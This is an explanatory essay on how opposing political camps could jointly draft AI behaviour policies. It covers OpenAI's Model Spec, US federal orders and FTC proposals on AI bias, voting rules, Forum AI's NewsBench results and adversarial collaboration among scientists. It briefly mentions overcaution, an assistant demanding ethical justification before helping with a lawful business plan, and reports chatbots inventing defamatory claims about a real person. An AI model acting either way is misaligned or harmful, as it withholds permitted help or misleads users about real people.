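# Joint drafting of AI behaviour rules by opposing political camps

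## What a jointly written behaviour policy is

A behaviour policy is a document that sets out how an AI model should act, including what it should help with, what it should refuse, whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict, and how it should handle questions that divide the public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. A jointly written behaviour policy is one that people from opposing political camps draft or approve together, under a procedure they have agreed on. Involving both sides is meant to win wider acceptance for rules on topics such as abortion or gun control, though they may fail to agree on any rule.

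OpenAI's own staff write the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an "open internal process" in which any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The document contains a small set of hard rules, which no user can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Most hard rules are prohibitions, for example on helping with catastrophic or physical harm. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, because only an explicit instruction can override them, and a rule about abortion would most naturally belong with them. The document also uses short examples to show which answers comply. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the answer should supply it, and demanding an ethical justification first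 breaks the rule.

The guidance on political questions is fairly general. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions that don't promote any particular agenda. Most people could agree to that, but they would disagree about what an answer without an agenda looks like.

The policy text shapes the model indirectly. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not yet very useful. In a second stage, called post-training, people or another model working from the policy grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers with higher grades more likely. The developer then tests the result. OpenAI, for example, has released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with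 a small number of examples. OpenAI gives several reasons why a model's behaviour doesn't fully match the text. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach something contrary to it, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. So even if two camps agree on a sentence in the policy, the model may not follow it.

OpenAI thinks that even a sufficiently capable model could not work out the right conduct without written guidance, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make between values. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American advocacy groups that work on technology and free expression, argue that nobody can complete post-training without making choices, so developers have no purely factual version of a model to go back to. If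 they are right, a model will always reflect somebody's judgement, and the remaining question is whose judgement it will be.

### Three ways to answer one question

Take a user who asks a chatbot, "Should abortion be legal?" The user wants a judgement, which is different from wanting to know what the law currently allows. A behaviour policy could contain any of these clauses:

- Clause A: the model leads with one camp's case and then notes the objections to it.
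- Clause B: the model gives each side's strongest case at equal length and takes no side.
- Clause C: the model declines to discuss the matter.

Clause A has two versions, depending on which camp goes first, and each camp would probably vote for the version that puts it first. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) gives reasons for caution about treating Clause B as the neutral choice. What seems neutral to one person seems biased to another, and a moderate opinion between left and right is a political position too. Someone who regards abortion as killing, or as a basic right, may feel that equal length already concedes too much. The brief still suggests that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and it proposes eight techniques for approximating it. On that view, Clause B could be more neutral than Clause A without being completely neutral. Clause C avoids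 taking a side in words but leaves the user with no help.

A camp is a group of people who share a position on a disputed question and oppose another group's position on it. Here one camp wants abortion to be legal and the other wants the law to forbid it. (Plenty of people hold views in between, which is a real difficulty for anyone picking the drafters.)

The approval rule is the condition a clause must meet before the drafters adopt it, and it can change which clauses are adopted. Suppose there are 100 drafters, 60 from the first camp and 40 from the second. Clause A, worded to favour the first camp, gets 61 votes, 57 from the first camp and 4 from the second. Clause B gets 57 votes, 33 from the first camp and 24 from the second. Both have a simple majority, and Clause A has more votes. But if a clause needs at least half of each camp, Clause A fails with only 10% of the second camp, while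 Clause B passes with 55% of the first and 60% of the second. A bridging method, which ranks or selects items by how far people who usually disagree both approve of them, would also put Clause B first. Community Notes, the system on the social network X for adding context to posts, uses bridging to pick the notes it shows.

If the threshold were raised to 70% of each camp, neither clause would pass. This is gridlock, where the drafters adopt no rule because each camp can block the other. Users will still ask about abortion, so the model needs a fallback, which is what it does when the drafters have not agreed on a clause for a question. Clause C or the developer's existing default could serve as the fallback.

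Legitimacy is the reason to accept that risk. A rule is legitimate when people accept that it came out of a fair process and that they should follow it, even if they would have chosen another. An opponent of abortion who dislikes Clause B might still put up with it because she knows that people who share her view helped to write it and could have stopped it. Whether people react this way is an empirical question, and if they don't, joint drafting does little except cause delay.

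### Consultation, balanced panels and joint power

People often confuse three arrangements that give the camps very different amounts of power. A developer can consult the public, asking for opinions and then deciding for itself. It can balance a panel, giving both camps seats without settling what the panel can do. Or it can give opposing camps joint power to write clauses, veto them, or both.

Consultation, a balanced panel and joint drafting with a veto differ in what happens when one camp objects to a clause. After a consultation, the developer can read the objections and adopt the clause anyway. It can do the same if a balanced panel only advises. If an evenly split panel decides by simple majority, the clause can pass with a single vote from the objecting camp. Under joint drafting with a veto, the objecting camp can block the clause. A camp needs the power to write as well as the veto,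 because without a veto someone else can edit its text afterwards, and without the power to write it can only react to what the developer proposes.

OpenAI's published practice is to consult the public about its Model Spec. For the February 2025 version, it ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said the studies informed some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It also takes in feedback forms and public criticism, and has since run a larger public survey. Anthropic, too, has worked with members of the public, in an experiment named Collective Constitutional AI. But in the March 2026 account of OpenAI's process, the people who approve changes to the Model Spec all appear to work for OpenAI, and no outside camp has a vote or a veto. OpenAI has put the document in the public domain, so rival camps are free to rewrite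 it together, but their version would not bind the company.

By its own description, OpenAI has not given opposing camps joint power over its binding policy. This does not rule out attempts by other developers.

In the same account, OpenAI reports being pleasantly surprised that real consensus is often possible once the drafters write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. Scientists who run adversarial collaborations, in which rivals jointly design the work that will test their dispute, hope for something similar. OpenAI's remark is encouraging for joint drafting, but I would not rely on it much.

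 The people in OpenAI's process share an employer and a product to ship, and opponents on abortion share neither.

### Why the question became pressing in the United States

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). His complaint was that developers had built ideology into their models, above all "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a chatbot that held that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built in line with two principles:

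- Truth-seeking: models should answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models should be nonpartisan tools, and developers should not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

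The order covers federal purchasing only, and its preamble counsels hesitation about regulating how models work in the private market.

The White House budget office turned the principles into contract terms. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to require compliance in every new contract for a language model and to amend existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a channel for feedback. Agencies can also ask for the instructions that govern how a model responds when information is contradictory or open to interpretation, or for the results of bias tests, such as paired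 prompts on political topics. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Of the three abortion clauses, Clause B seems safest. Clause A looks like the sort of judgement the neutrality principle forbids, but the order lets vendors meet the principle's transparency requirement by disclosing their specifications, so a developer that published Clause A might have a defence. Clause C is harder to judge, since a refusal favours nobody but may leave a user without the analysis they wanted. Neither document requires vendors to involve opposing camps or includes a procedure for deciding whether an answer is neutral. In practice the buying agency decides, and it answers to whichever party holds the presidency.

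The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, then extended the argument to private companies. In December 2025 Trump had ordered it to issue a statement on state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on July 1, rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate answers, so a company that steers its system towards an undisclosed ideological objective may be deceiving them, and that complying with a state law does not excuse this. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which it described as appearing to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. Rozen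 and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could put a company at risk.

A company may be able to avoid the charge by describing its model's aims truthfully. A published behaviour policy does something like this, but it may not be enough, because the proposal calls for disclosures as persistent and prominent as the expectations they correct, and few consumers will read a long document on a developer's website.

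Objections came from groups that are seldom on the same side. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2026) treats the Model Spec as editorial decisions protected by the First Amendment, much like a social network's moderation rules. It also rejects the claim that obeying anti-discrimination law deceives consumers, who may well expect companies to obey the law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with an agency deciding which papers had put ideology before accuracy and must print a disclaimer. They add that a future commission could use the same power over climate science or vaccine safety.

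Groups more sympathetic to the administration's economic aims also criticised the proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favours a uniform national policy but found little practical guidance in the proposal, and noted that the major developers already warn users about errors. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws and opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing".

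In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts much of the proposal: AI products are not exempt from the law on deception, a company's motive is irrelevant, and fine print does not cure a misleading impression. But he points out that all its examples of improper steering run in one political direction, while a footnote exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits that also depart from what the user asked for. He also argues that "accuracy" is undefined in the proposal and cannot settle questions of judgement. A system can get a date wrong, but there is no single best advice about a marriage, or verdict on a contested piece of history, against which the FTC could measure a distortion. "Should abortion be legal?" is surely a question of judgement too, so an accuracy standard cannot choose between Clause A and Clause B.

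The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether or when it would formally release the statement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed on August 19. Even a final version would be a nonbinding account of how the FTC reads existing law, as Sayyed notes, and the agency would have to test that reading case by case.

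## Choosing the disputed question and who speaks for each side

An answer to "Should abortion be legal?" mixes different kinds of claims, and opposing camps shouldn't have the same power over all of them. Some are factual, such as what Texas law allows. Others are value judgments, such as how much moral weight a fetus has at ten weeks and whether the state should enforce anyone's view of that. The drafters also have to choose how the model presents the answer, including whether it writes "fetus" or "unborn child".

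| Part of the answer | Kind | What should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What a given state's law allows | Fact | Statutes and court rulings |
| Whether abortion raises the risk of breast cancer | Fact | Medical research |
| When a fetus can feel pain | Fact, still disputed | Research, with the uncertainty stated |
| Whether a fetus has a right to life | Value | No evidence can; the camps agree how the model treats it |
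| Which case comes first, and at what length | Presentation | Approval by both camps |

Joint approval works badly for facts because a claim's truth doesn't depend on who approves of it. For years some opponents of abortion argued that it raises the risk of breast cancer. In 2003 the US National Cancer Institute brought together more than 100 specialists, who concluded that it does not. If including that finding required approval from half of each camp, abortion opponents could block it. The camps could also leave users less informed by agreeing to drop both the cancer finding and a fact that the other side finds awkward, for instance that many European countries allow abortion on request only in roughly the first 12 to 14 weeks.

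Bargaining over values doesn't have this drawback. No study can establish how much moral weight a fetus has, so acceptance by people who disagree is about the best standard available. The camps may even know more than the developer about how to present the issue, since each can tell which words its own members will hear as loaded.

The line between the kinds is less clear than the table suggests. Derbyshire and Bockmann (2020), who disagree about the morality of abortion, reviewed the evidence together in *Reconsidering fetal pain* and argued that neuroscience cannot definitively rule out pain before 24 weeks. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reviewed the evidence again in 2022 and judged pain unlikely before 28 weeks. The camps should not vote on who is right, but they could usefully agree on how the model should describe an unsettled finding. Deciding which facts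 to mention is also a matter of presentation. About 1% of reported US abortions take place at 21 weeks or later, which is several thousand a year, and one camp would prefer the model to give only the percentage, the other only the count.

In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises the evaluation company, proposes that a model should be decisive where the evidence points overwhelmingly one way and give each side's strongest case where an issue is really contested. This rule is sensible, but a camp could gain equal time for its own view by getting a settled finding reclassified as contested. People who have no vote on the clause should therefore decide which questions are settled and which are contested, by asking whether any evidence could, in principle, change the answer.

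### Camps by party or by position

The quickest way to form two American camps is to recruit Democrats and Republicans, but on abortion the Republican camp would probably be divided. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 63% of American adults wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and 36% wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the split was 85% to 14%. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, it was 41% to 57%.

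Suppose the organisers give each party 100 seats and fill them at random. On average, the Republican side will have 57 opponents of legal abortion and 41 supporters, and the Democratic side will have another 14 opponents. If a clause needs half of each party, it can pass with the votes of the 41 Republican supporters and 9 Republican opponents, even if all 14 Democratic opponents vote against it. Its sponsors could truthfully call it bipartisan, although only 9 of the panel's 71 opponents, about 13%, voted for it. If the camps were formed by position on abortion instead, the same clause would fail badly.

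If the veto is meant to protect the people who would most object to a clause, those people have to hold it, which is a reason to recruit by position on the issue rather than by party. The PARETO study, an experiment on AI answers to divisive questions, also forms its camps by issue. Recruiting by party has practical advantages, though. The same panel can cover abortion, guns and immigration, and party membership is easy to check. Recruiting by position requires screening people for every topic, and someone who wants to sabotage the other camp can lie to get a seat in it.

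Which side a person belongs on depends on how the question is worded. Gallup found in 2023 that 69% of Americans thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, 37% in the second and 22% in the third. Many people would therefore change sides depending on which stage of pregnancy the question covered, so the organisers need to settle the wording before they recruit anyone.

Many people will fit neither camp, however the question is worded. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 54% of Americans called themselves pro-choice and 41% pro-life, but when asked about the law, half wanted abortion to be legal only under certain circumstances, while 35% wanted it legal under any circumstances and 12% under none. Organisers could push this middle half to pick the nearer side, which would probably make both camps more moderate, or seat them as a third group with votes but no veto. Leaving them out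 would make gridlock more likely and misrepresent the public.

Northern Ireland's Assembly does something close to this. Its members register as unionist (in favour of staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (in favour of joining Ireland) or other, and certain decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. The others' votes count towards the overall total but not towards the share required from either side. The Alliance Party, which registers as other and won 17 of the 90 seats in 2022, has long objected that this makes its votes worth less. A drafting panel that gives its middle group no veto should expect the same complaint.

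A developer with users in a hundred countries can't use one pair of camps, such as the American one, everywhere. Northern Ireland's main divide, for example, concerns the border, and opponents of abortion sit on both sides of it, so camps of unionists and nationalists would suit a clause on Irish unity but not one on abortion. In Taiwan the deepest split is over relations with China, and in Belgium language matters a great deal. Even in Community Notes, disagreement has a second axis besides the familiar one.

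### What partisans get wrong about each other

People who draft rules with their opponents will guess what those opponents can accept, and they tend to guess badly. For *The Perception Gap* (2019), the research group More in Common asked about 2,100 Americans after the 2018 midterm elections what share of the other party held various views. Democrats and Republicans both thought that about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%. The most politically engaged groups guessed worst, and people who paid little attention to politics were roughly three times as accurate. The error also grew with education among Democrats, but not among Republicans.

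Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, asked more than 2,000 Americans to answer a questionnaire about moral concerns, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as a typical liberal or conservative. Participants exaggerated how far apart the two groups were, and liberals exaggerated most.

Some of this may come from how people estimate percentages. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2018) showed in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* that people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones on many subjects, because they hedge towards the middle when unsure. Hedging could partly explain a guess of 55% when the true figure is 30%. But it doesn't easily explain why the keenest partisans make the least accurate guesses, and they are the people most likely to volunteer for a drafting panel.

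For Clause B, the equal-length answer, there is a cheap remedy: each camp writes its own case and nobody else's.

### Advocates, and Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

An organised advocate can bring followers along. If a national anti-abortion group signs Clause B, for example, its members may accept it too. But an advocacy group raises money from the dispute and may lose supporters by conceding anything. Leaders can also misread their own side. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that American state politicians of both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. It also matters which groups are invited. The organisers of a cross-party meeting on AI in New Orleans, for example, kept industry out.

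In August 2025, Meta gave the conservative activist Robby Starbuck a role as part of a lawsuit settlement. Starbuck, known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, had sued in April because Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. According to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, he became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team, working on political bias and on "hallucinations", meaning facts that a model makes up. He called himself "a voice for conservatives".

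Starbuck had asked for $5 million, but Duffy reported for CNN in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta would not discuss any payment or say whether it had other advisers of this kind. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* also reports that the exact terms of the deal are undisclosed. In a joint statement, Starbuck and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, credited the company with "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias but gave no figures for either.

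The settlement combined factual errors and political bias, which should be handled separately. Whether Starbuck was at the Capitol is a factual question, and Meta could have corrected the error without consulting any conservative. Political bias is mostly a matter of values and presentation, so a conservative's objections are useful, but so are a progressive's, and Meta announced no equivalent role for one. An advocate with a say over both problems can also let his politics influence the factual corrections. DeSmog's *Meta Put a Climate Change Denier in Charge of Fighting AI Bias* objected to the appointment because of Starbuck's record of denying climate science. By the standards of joint drafting, he is only a consultant from one camp, because the public terms give him no vote or veto and no conservative body chose him.

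In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over similar falsehoods, including invented accusations of sexual assault. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in July 2026 without deciding whether Google had defamed him (Leonard, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). If suing earns a seat, the seats will go to people with a good legal claim and the money to pursue it.

Meta has since changed the people on its own side. Allen (2026) reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* that Kaplan is leaving. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta hires bipartisan political team* that the company had hired executives with ties to both parties. Executives answer to Meta whatever their party, so hiring them doesn't give either camp a say.

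### Experts, and Forum AI

Credentialed experts can tell settled findings from open questions, but nobody elected them, and a camp may regard their profession as part of the other side. For example, the main American college of obstetricians publicly supports access to abortion, while a smaller association of obstetricians opposes it. An abortion opponent will reasonably ask which group supplied the panel's doctors.

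Forum AI's business relies on experts to judge answers to political questions. Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who later ran news at Meta, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI safety there. Its experts include Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former Speaker of the House.

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* sets out four principles:

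- Experts must be able to set their own views aside and state the competing positions fairly. They need not be nonpartisan.
- They must have public reputations to lose, which makes it harder for anyone to pressure or capture them.
- Together they should reason better than current AI systems on the hardest political questions.
- They should come from different professions, because a former policymaker, a reporter and an academic each catch different distortions.

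Under these principles, the company welcomes party balance but does not treat it as an end in itself, and it warns that a strict headcount can crowd out independent thinkers. This approach is reasonable for getting good evaluations, but it also means that the experts don't represent anybody. McCarthy lost the speakership in 2023 when eight Republicans voted with the Democrats to remove him, so his approval of a clause would hardly bind the right of his party. Reputation is a doubtful safeguard too. Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, tracked forecasts by 284 experts and found that those most in demand with the media were, if anything, less accurate. Forecasting differs from judging whether an answer is fair, but fame doesn't seem a promising way to select experts for either.

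Forum AI trains AI models to judge answers as experts would, since experts can't read millions of them. *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the steps. Staff interview experts at length about what makes a good answer and turn the interviews into written criteria. The experts apply the criteria to real chatbot answers, and staff revise the criteria until different experts reach similar verdicts. Engineers then calibrate the AI judges on the experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to the company's own leadership.

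*Introducing NewsBench* reports that Forum AI kept adjusting the judges for NewsBench, its test of how chatbots handle news, until they agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time. It gives no separate target. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, at least for neutrality. Almost a quarter of the answers failed that check, and if the experts fail answers at a similar rate, a judge that passed everything would agree with them about three times in four. A single figure also doesn't show whether the Republican and Democratic experts agreed with each other, which matters most for joint drafting.

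The test put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and produced 12,542 answers. About 30% contained at least one factual error, with large differences between the products:

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 9% | left 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | left 13 times as often as right |
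| Grok | 43% | right 4 times as often as left |

The ratios show which way the failures leaned but don't measure how common they were. The headline result was that 90% of answers about the midterm elections had a material flaw, but material flaws included poor sources as well as errors and slant. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) put the share of election answers with a factual error at nearly 36%.

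One pair of prompts is close to what a drafting panel would want. The testers gave each chatbot the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and, separately, the statement that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both statements, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini engaged with each statement without endorsing it. A test like this only requires comparing two answers, so no expert has to rule on voter ID.

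Forum AI argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own systems because they have an interest in the result. Forum AI also has conflicts of interest. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reported that it evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and offers AI companies training data. Some of its experts are paid and others hold shares. Its $3 million of initial funding included money from the venture fund of Perplexity, whose AI search product competes with the four chatbots in NewsBench. These conflicts don't show that the results are wrong, but an abortion opponent deciding whether to trust a verdict would want to know about them.

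### Citizens chosen at random

A random sample can resemble the public more closely than any list of advocates or experts will. Ireland chose the 99 ordinary members of its Citizens' Assembly to match the census on age, sex, class and region, without a quota for views on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the issue supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66.4% of voters in a referendum voted to repeal the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly seems to have been a fair guide to public opinion.

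Small panels are much less reliable. Pew found that 8% of Americans want abortion to be illegal in all cases. A random panel of 12 people has a 37% chance (0.92^12) of including no one with that view. With 100 people the chance is close to zero, but only about eight of them would hold the view. If camps have vetoes, the organisers should therefore sort people by position first and then draw at random within each camp.

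Ordinary citizens also arrive without much knowledge, so whoever writes their briefings gains influence. They have no followers either, so an abortion opponent who has never heard of the 50 people on her side has little reason to feel that they signed on her behalf.

One way round this is to give the three kinds of participant different jobs. Only citizens, sorted by their position on the question, would vote. Advocates would write the case for their own camp, and legal and medical specialists would check the facts. The weakness is that advocates might well denounce a clause they helped to write but had no power to stop.

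## Setting ground rules: lessons from rival scientists

Drafters from two camps should agree on rules for working together before anyone proposes a clause. Once a draft exists, each side can see which procedure would help it. Scientists with rival theories face the same problem when they design experiments, and a few have dealt with it through adversarial collaboration, in which they design the test together.

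The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". Scientists normally argue in print, where a critic attacks a paper, the author replies, and the critic answers the reply. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman calls this "angry science" and complains that critics tend to caricature a position and then refute the weakest argument in the caricature. He and two colleagues presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in 2001, but the psychologist Edwin Locke told them that he and two "antagonists" had already done much the same, and the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) to credit the earlier work.

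### How a collaboration runs

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out a protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* after working through their own dispute. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since built on it at the University of Pennsylvania, where their Adversarial Collaboration Project helps rival social scientists run joint studies.

Each side begins by stating the other's position and revises the statement until the other side accepts it as fair. Clark (2022), in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, advises rivals to keep working on a definition of their disagreement until everyone accepts it. Partisans are so bad at guessing each other's views that this step might be worth taking on its own. For example, if a supporter of legal abortion writes that her opponents want to jail women who end pregnancies, the opponents in the group will quickly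 tell her how many of them want that.

The two sides then agree on a test and on what result would count against each of them. Clark calls these the "conditions of falsifiability". She told Berger (2022, *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*) that everyone has to name a study that could come out either way and promise to change their view at least slightly if it goes against them. Under the 2001 protocol, an arbiter writes down these predictions and how each side would interpret a result it didn't expect.

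The written record matters because people who lose a test can quickly explain the result away. Kahneman noticed this about forty years before his lecture, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when he lost a test she had designed. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". In his view, people do this in good faith, and it happens because adjusting a theory slightly to fit a known result is much easier than foreseeing the adjustment.

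The arbiter is someone both sides trust. She collects the data, settles disagreements about design and keeps control of the results. If one side refuses to cooperate, she can publish with the other and report the refusal. Under the protocol, participants also assume that the initial study will be inconclusive, so each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results. Everyone works to deadlines, because delays tend to cause conflict.

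Finally, the rivals publish together, whichever side the results favour. If they still disagree about what the results mean, each writes a separate discussion of a length agreed in advance.

### What happened when rivals tried it

The dispute behind the 2001 protocol was about Linda, a character in a well-known psychology problem who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed people were judging by resemblance. Ralph Hertwig suspected some of them took "and" to mean bank tellers plus feminists.

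With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, Kahneman and Hertwig asked students how many of 100 women like Linda would fit a description, giving different groups different descriptions. The average was 24.6 for "bank tellers" and 40.2 for a wording that Hertwig had proposed to remove the ambiguity, so Kahneman seemed to be right. Hertwig then asked to drop an extra "filler" item from the questionnaire, and the gap vanished (21.4 against 21.8). Kahneman asked for five filler items and a ranking task, and the gap returned (14.3 against 22.8). The two men reported that they still disagreed, but they had learned that the effect depended on the surrounding questions, which they had not been arguing about.

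A later dispute ended better. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed adults how they felt at random moments, found no such plateau. The two men then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Mellers facilitating. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reported in *Income and emotional well-being* that happiness did level off, at around $100,000, but only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. For everyone else it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster. They also found that the first study had missed this because its yes-or-no questions could separate unhappy people from the rest, but not the fairly happy from the very happy.

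Income and happiness was an unusually good subject for the method because both men accepted the same large dataset, which turned out to contain the pattern each had reported.

The test of two theories of consciousness was bigger and less friendly. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts work together, and its supporters look mainly to the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed to predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither collected the data. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) showed images to 256 people while recording their brain activity by three methods, and published the results in *Nature*. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal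 activity when an image disappeared, but it was mostly absent. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but those areas mostly didn't.

The quarrel began before the paper came out. The consortium presented early results in June 2023, and 124 researchers signed an open letter that September calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Among other things, they objected that the experiments had tested some theorists' particular predictions and not the core of the theory. Critics repeated the charge of pseudoscience in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and defenders replied. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to bring political camps together, because the collaboration bound only the people who had signed up to it and not their colleagues.

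An AI-assisted collaboration published in June 2026 went more smoothly. Psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they do so more when that group is also a minority where they live. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract each camp's claims, organise them and propose experiments. The researchers refined the proposals into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated minorities in general, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the camps were closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses.

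The paper doesn't compare its procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed. It suggests that the AI can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be awkward for drafters whose dispute is about whether AI models are impartial, but a model could still sort their claims if both camps checked its work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, but their views barely moved. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage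 point. The two groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%.

In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, skilled generalist forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious about that milestone, but this doesn't show who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute still works on such disputes, and its *About FRI* lists adversarial collaboration on the future of AI among its methods.

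Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the authors coded as complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with conditions. Most reported little or no personal conflict.

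These figures are probably too optimistic. Every respondent came from a project that had reached publication or was close to it, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Clark also warns in slides that such projects are more likely than ordinary ones to derail. Kahneman expected few conversions anyway, because he thought people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters. But in all his own collaborations, the rivals ended on friendlier terms than they had started.

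### What carries over to writing rules

The poor record on changing minds matters less for a drafting panel than it might seem, because an opponent of abortion only needs to accept a clause about how a chatbot discusses the subject, not change her view of it.

In another respect, the drafters have the harder job. Mellers and her co-authors considered their project a success even though they never agreed, because it produced surprising results and new hypotheses. Two scientists can publish a joint paper with two conflicting discussions and let readers make up their own minds. But a developer wouldn't know how to train a model from a clause with two conflicting interpretations attached. The right to dissent is therefore useful for recording objections, but the drafters still have to reach a decision.

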